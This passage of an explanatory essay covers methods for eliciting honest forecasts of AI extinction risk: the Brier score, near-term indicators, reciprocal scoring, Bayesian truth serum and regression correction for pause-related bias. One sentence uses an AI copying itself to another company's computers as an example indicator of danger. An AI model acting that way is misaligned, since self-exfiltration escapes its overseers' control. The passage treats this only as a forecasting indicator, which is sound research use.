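When a question will have a known answer, forecasters can be given a reason to report exactly what they believe. A proper scoring rule is a formula under which honesty gets the best expected score. The best-known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For someone who believes the probability is *p* but reports *r*, the expected score is

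*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero only when *r* equals *p*. A researcher who believes 10% and reports 10% expects a score of 0.09. If she reports 2% because she dislikes what campaigners will do with her answer, she expects a score of 0.0964.

Rewarding accurate forecasts fails for extinction, because no one would be left to collect the prize. A forecaster who wants the money cares only about the score if humanity survives. That score is *r*², where *r* is the reported probability of extinction and lower scores are better, so the best report is zero. The reward therefore pushes estimates down, as dislike of a pause does.

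Survival would also be weak evidence about who was right. A forecaster who put the risk at 2% gave survival a 98% chance, and one who put it at 20% gave survival an 80% chance, so survival favours the first by a factor of only about 1.2. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback is slow and good proxies for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

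The simplest substitute is to score forecasts of near-term indicators, which are events that should happen sooner if the danger is large, such as an AI copying itself to another company's computers within three years. This rewards care and shows who expects too little progress. However, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell skill from luck, and there are few good indicators of extinction risk. Forecasters can also predict every indicator honestly but let their dislike of a pause influence their judgement of whether those events would lead to extinction.

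### Predicting one another

Reciprocal scoring scores forecasts against other people's forecasts when the outcome is missing. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median. If everybody expects the other group to look for the truth, the best way to match its median is to look for the truth too. *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer the stable "Schelling point", the answer people choose when they have to agree without talking.

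Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One randomly assigned group could win $100 prizes for accuracy, and another for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A lottery decided the winners in a third group.

On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median participant scored −0.53 with prizes for accuracy, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with the lottery. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards matching the panel, therefore worked about as well as prizes for accuracy. On a second measure, which covered the whole range that each person thought possible, it did slightly worse than the prizes but still better than the lottery.

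These questions had answers within a month, and participants could look up recent figures. Nobody can check forecasts of extinction this way, and several weaknesses of the method are more serious there. One is that forecasters can match each other without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over a century. The three would share the prize whether they all answered zero, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious analysis. A quick search about AI finds the published median of 5%, so many forecasters might write that.

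Rewarding respondents for matching another group's forecast also encourages them to copy any bias they expect that group to have. Suppose a researcher believes the risk is 10% but expects the others to say 4% because they dislike a pause. If she cares three times as much about matching them as about the truth, her best answer is (10% + 3 × 4%) / 4 = 5.5%. Karger and colleagues reply that organisers should recruit people with strong records, whom others will expect to be unbiased. But no one has a record of forecasting extinction, so the choice of panel largely determines the answer. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 tournament in which the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%, so a prize for matching the experts would reward an answer about eight times as high as a prize for matching the superforecasters.

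Private knowledge is also a problem, because a forecaster gains nothing from a fact that the other group doesn't know. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But even a large team can't find an AI company's confidential test results by searching.

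Bayesian truth serum, invented by the economist Drazen Prelec, rewards honest answers even when the true answer is unknown. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They score well if their answer is more common than people predicted. For example, if 47% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more but the typical prediction was 30%, those researchers each score log(0.47 / 0.30) = 0.45. The rest score log(0.53 / 0.70) = −0.28. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

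The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. A researcher who believes the risk is high tends to expect more people to share that view than a sceptic would. She therefore expects the average prediction to underestimate how many people share her answer, which makes that answer her best choice. Karger and colleagues cite research in which the method improved honesty in online surveys.

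The proof that honest answers earn more assumes a common prior, meaning that everyone would hold the same beliefs given the same information. AI experts probably don't meet this condition, since sceptics and worried researchers still disagreed after weeks of sharing evidence. The method also rewards sincere answers even if they are inaccurate. It could stop a researcher who believes 10% from writing 1%, but it would reward that same answer from someone whose dislike of a pause had led her to believe it.

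### Correcting the average afterwards

An analyst who has measured everyone's dislike of a pause may be tempted to remove its influence with statistics. Suppose half of the experts put the risk at 2% and oppose a pause, while the other half put it at 20% and favour one. The average is 11%. A regression, which fits a line through the answers, gives

estimate = 20% − 18% × dislike,

where dislike is 1 for opponents and 0 for supporters. Setting dislike to 0 for everybody "corrects" the average to 20%.

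This is right only if dislike of a pause caused the whole gap. Suppose instead that everyone is unbiased and thinks a pause is worthwhile only if the risk is above 6.25%, as in the earlier example. Experts who believe the risk is 2% will then oppose a pause, and experts who believe it is 20% will favour one. The dislike follows from the belief, so there is no bias to correct and the right average is still 11%. The regression gives 20% because it replaces the sceptics' estimates with those of the worried experts.

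An analyst who suspected solution attraction could set everybody's liking for a pause to zero in the same data and report 2%. No one could tell from the survey answers which analyst was wrong. If dislike caused a fraction *s* of the gap and attraction caused none, the right average is 11% + 9% × *s*. Estimating *s* requires an experiment or other evidence about causes.

The evidence so far suggests that *s* is small. If dislike multiplied the opponents' odds by 0.72, the largest plausible effect of reading about an unwelcome remedy, they would have said 2.8% without that dislike, and the average would be 11.4%. If dislike lowered their odds by as much as the gap between American toxicologists in industry and those in universities, they would have said about 6.5% without it, and the average would be about 13%. A survey could publish the uncorrected 11% next to these corrected averages and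 state the assumption behind each.
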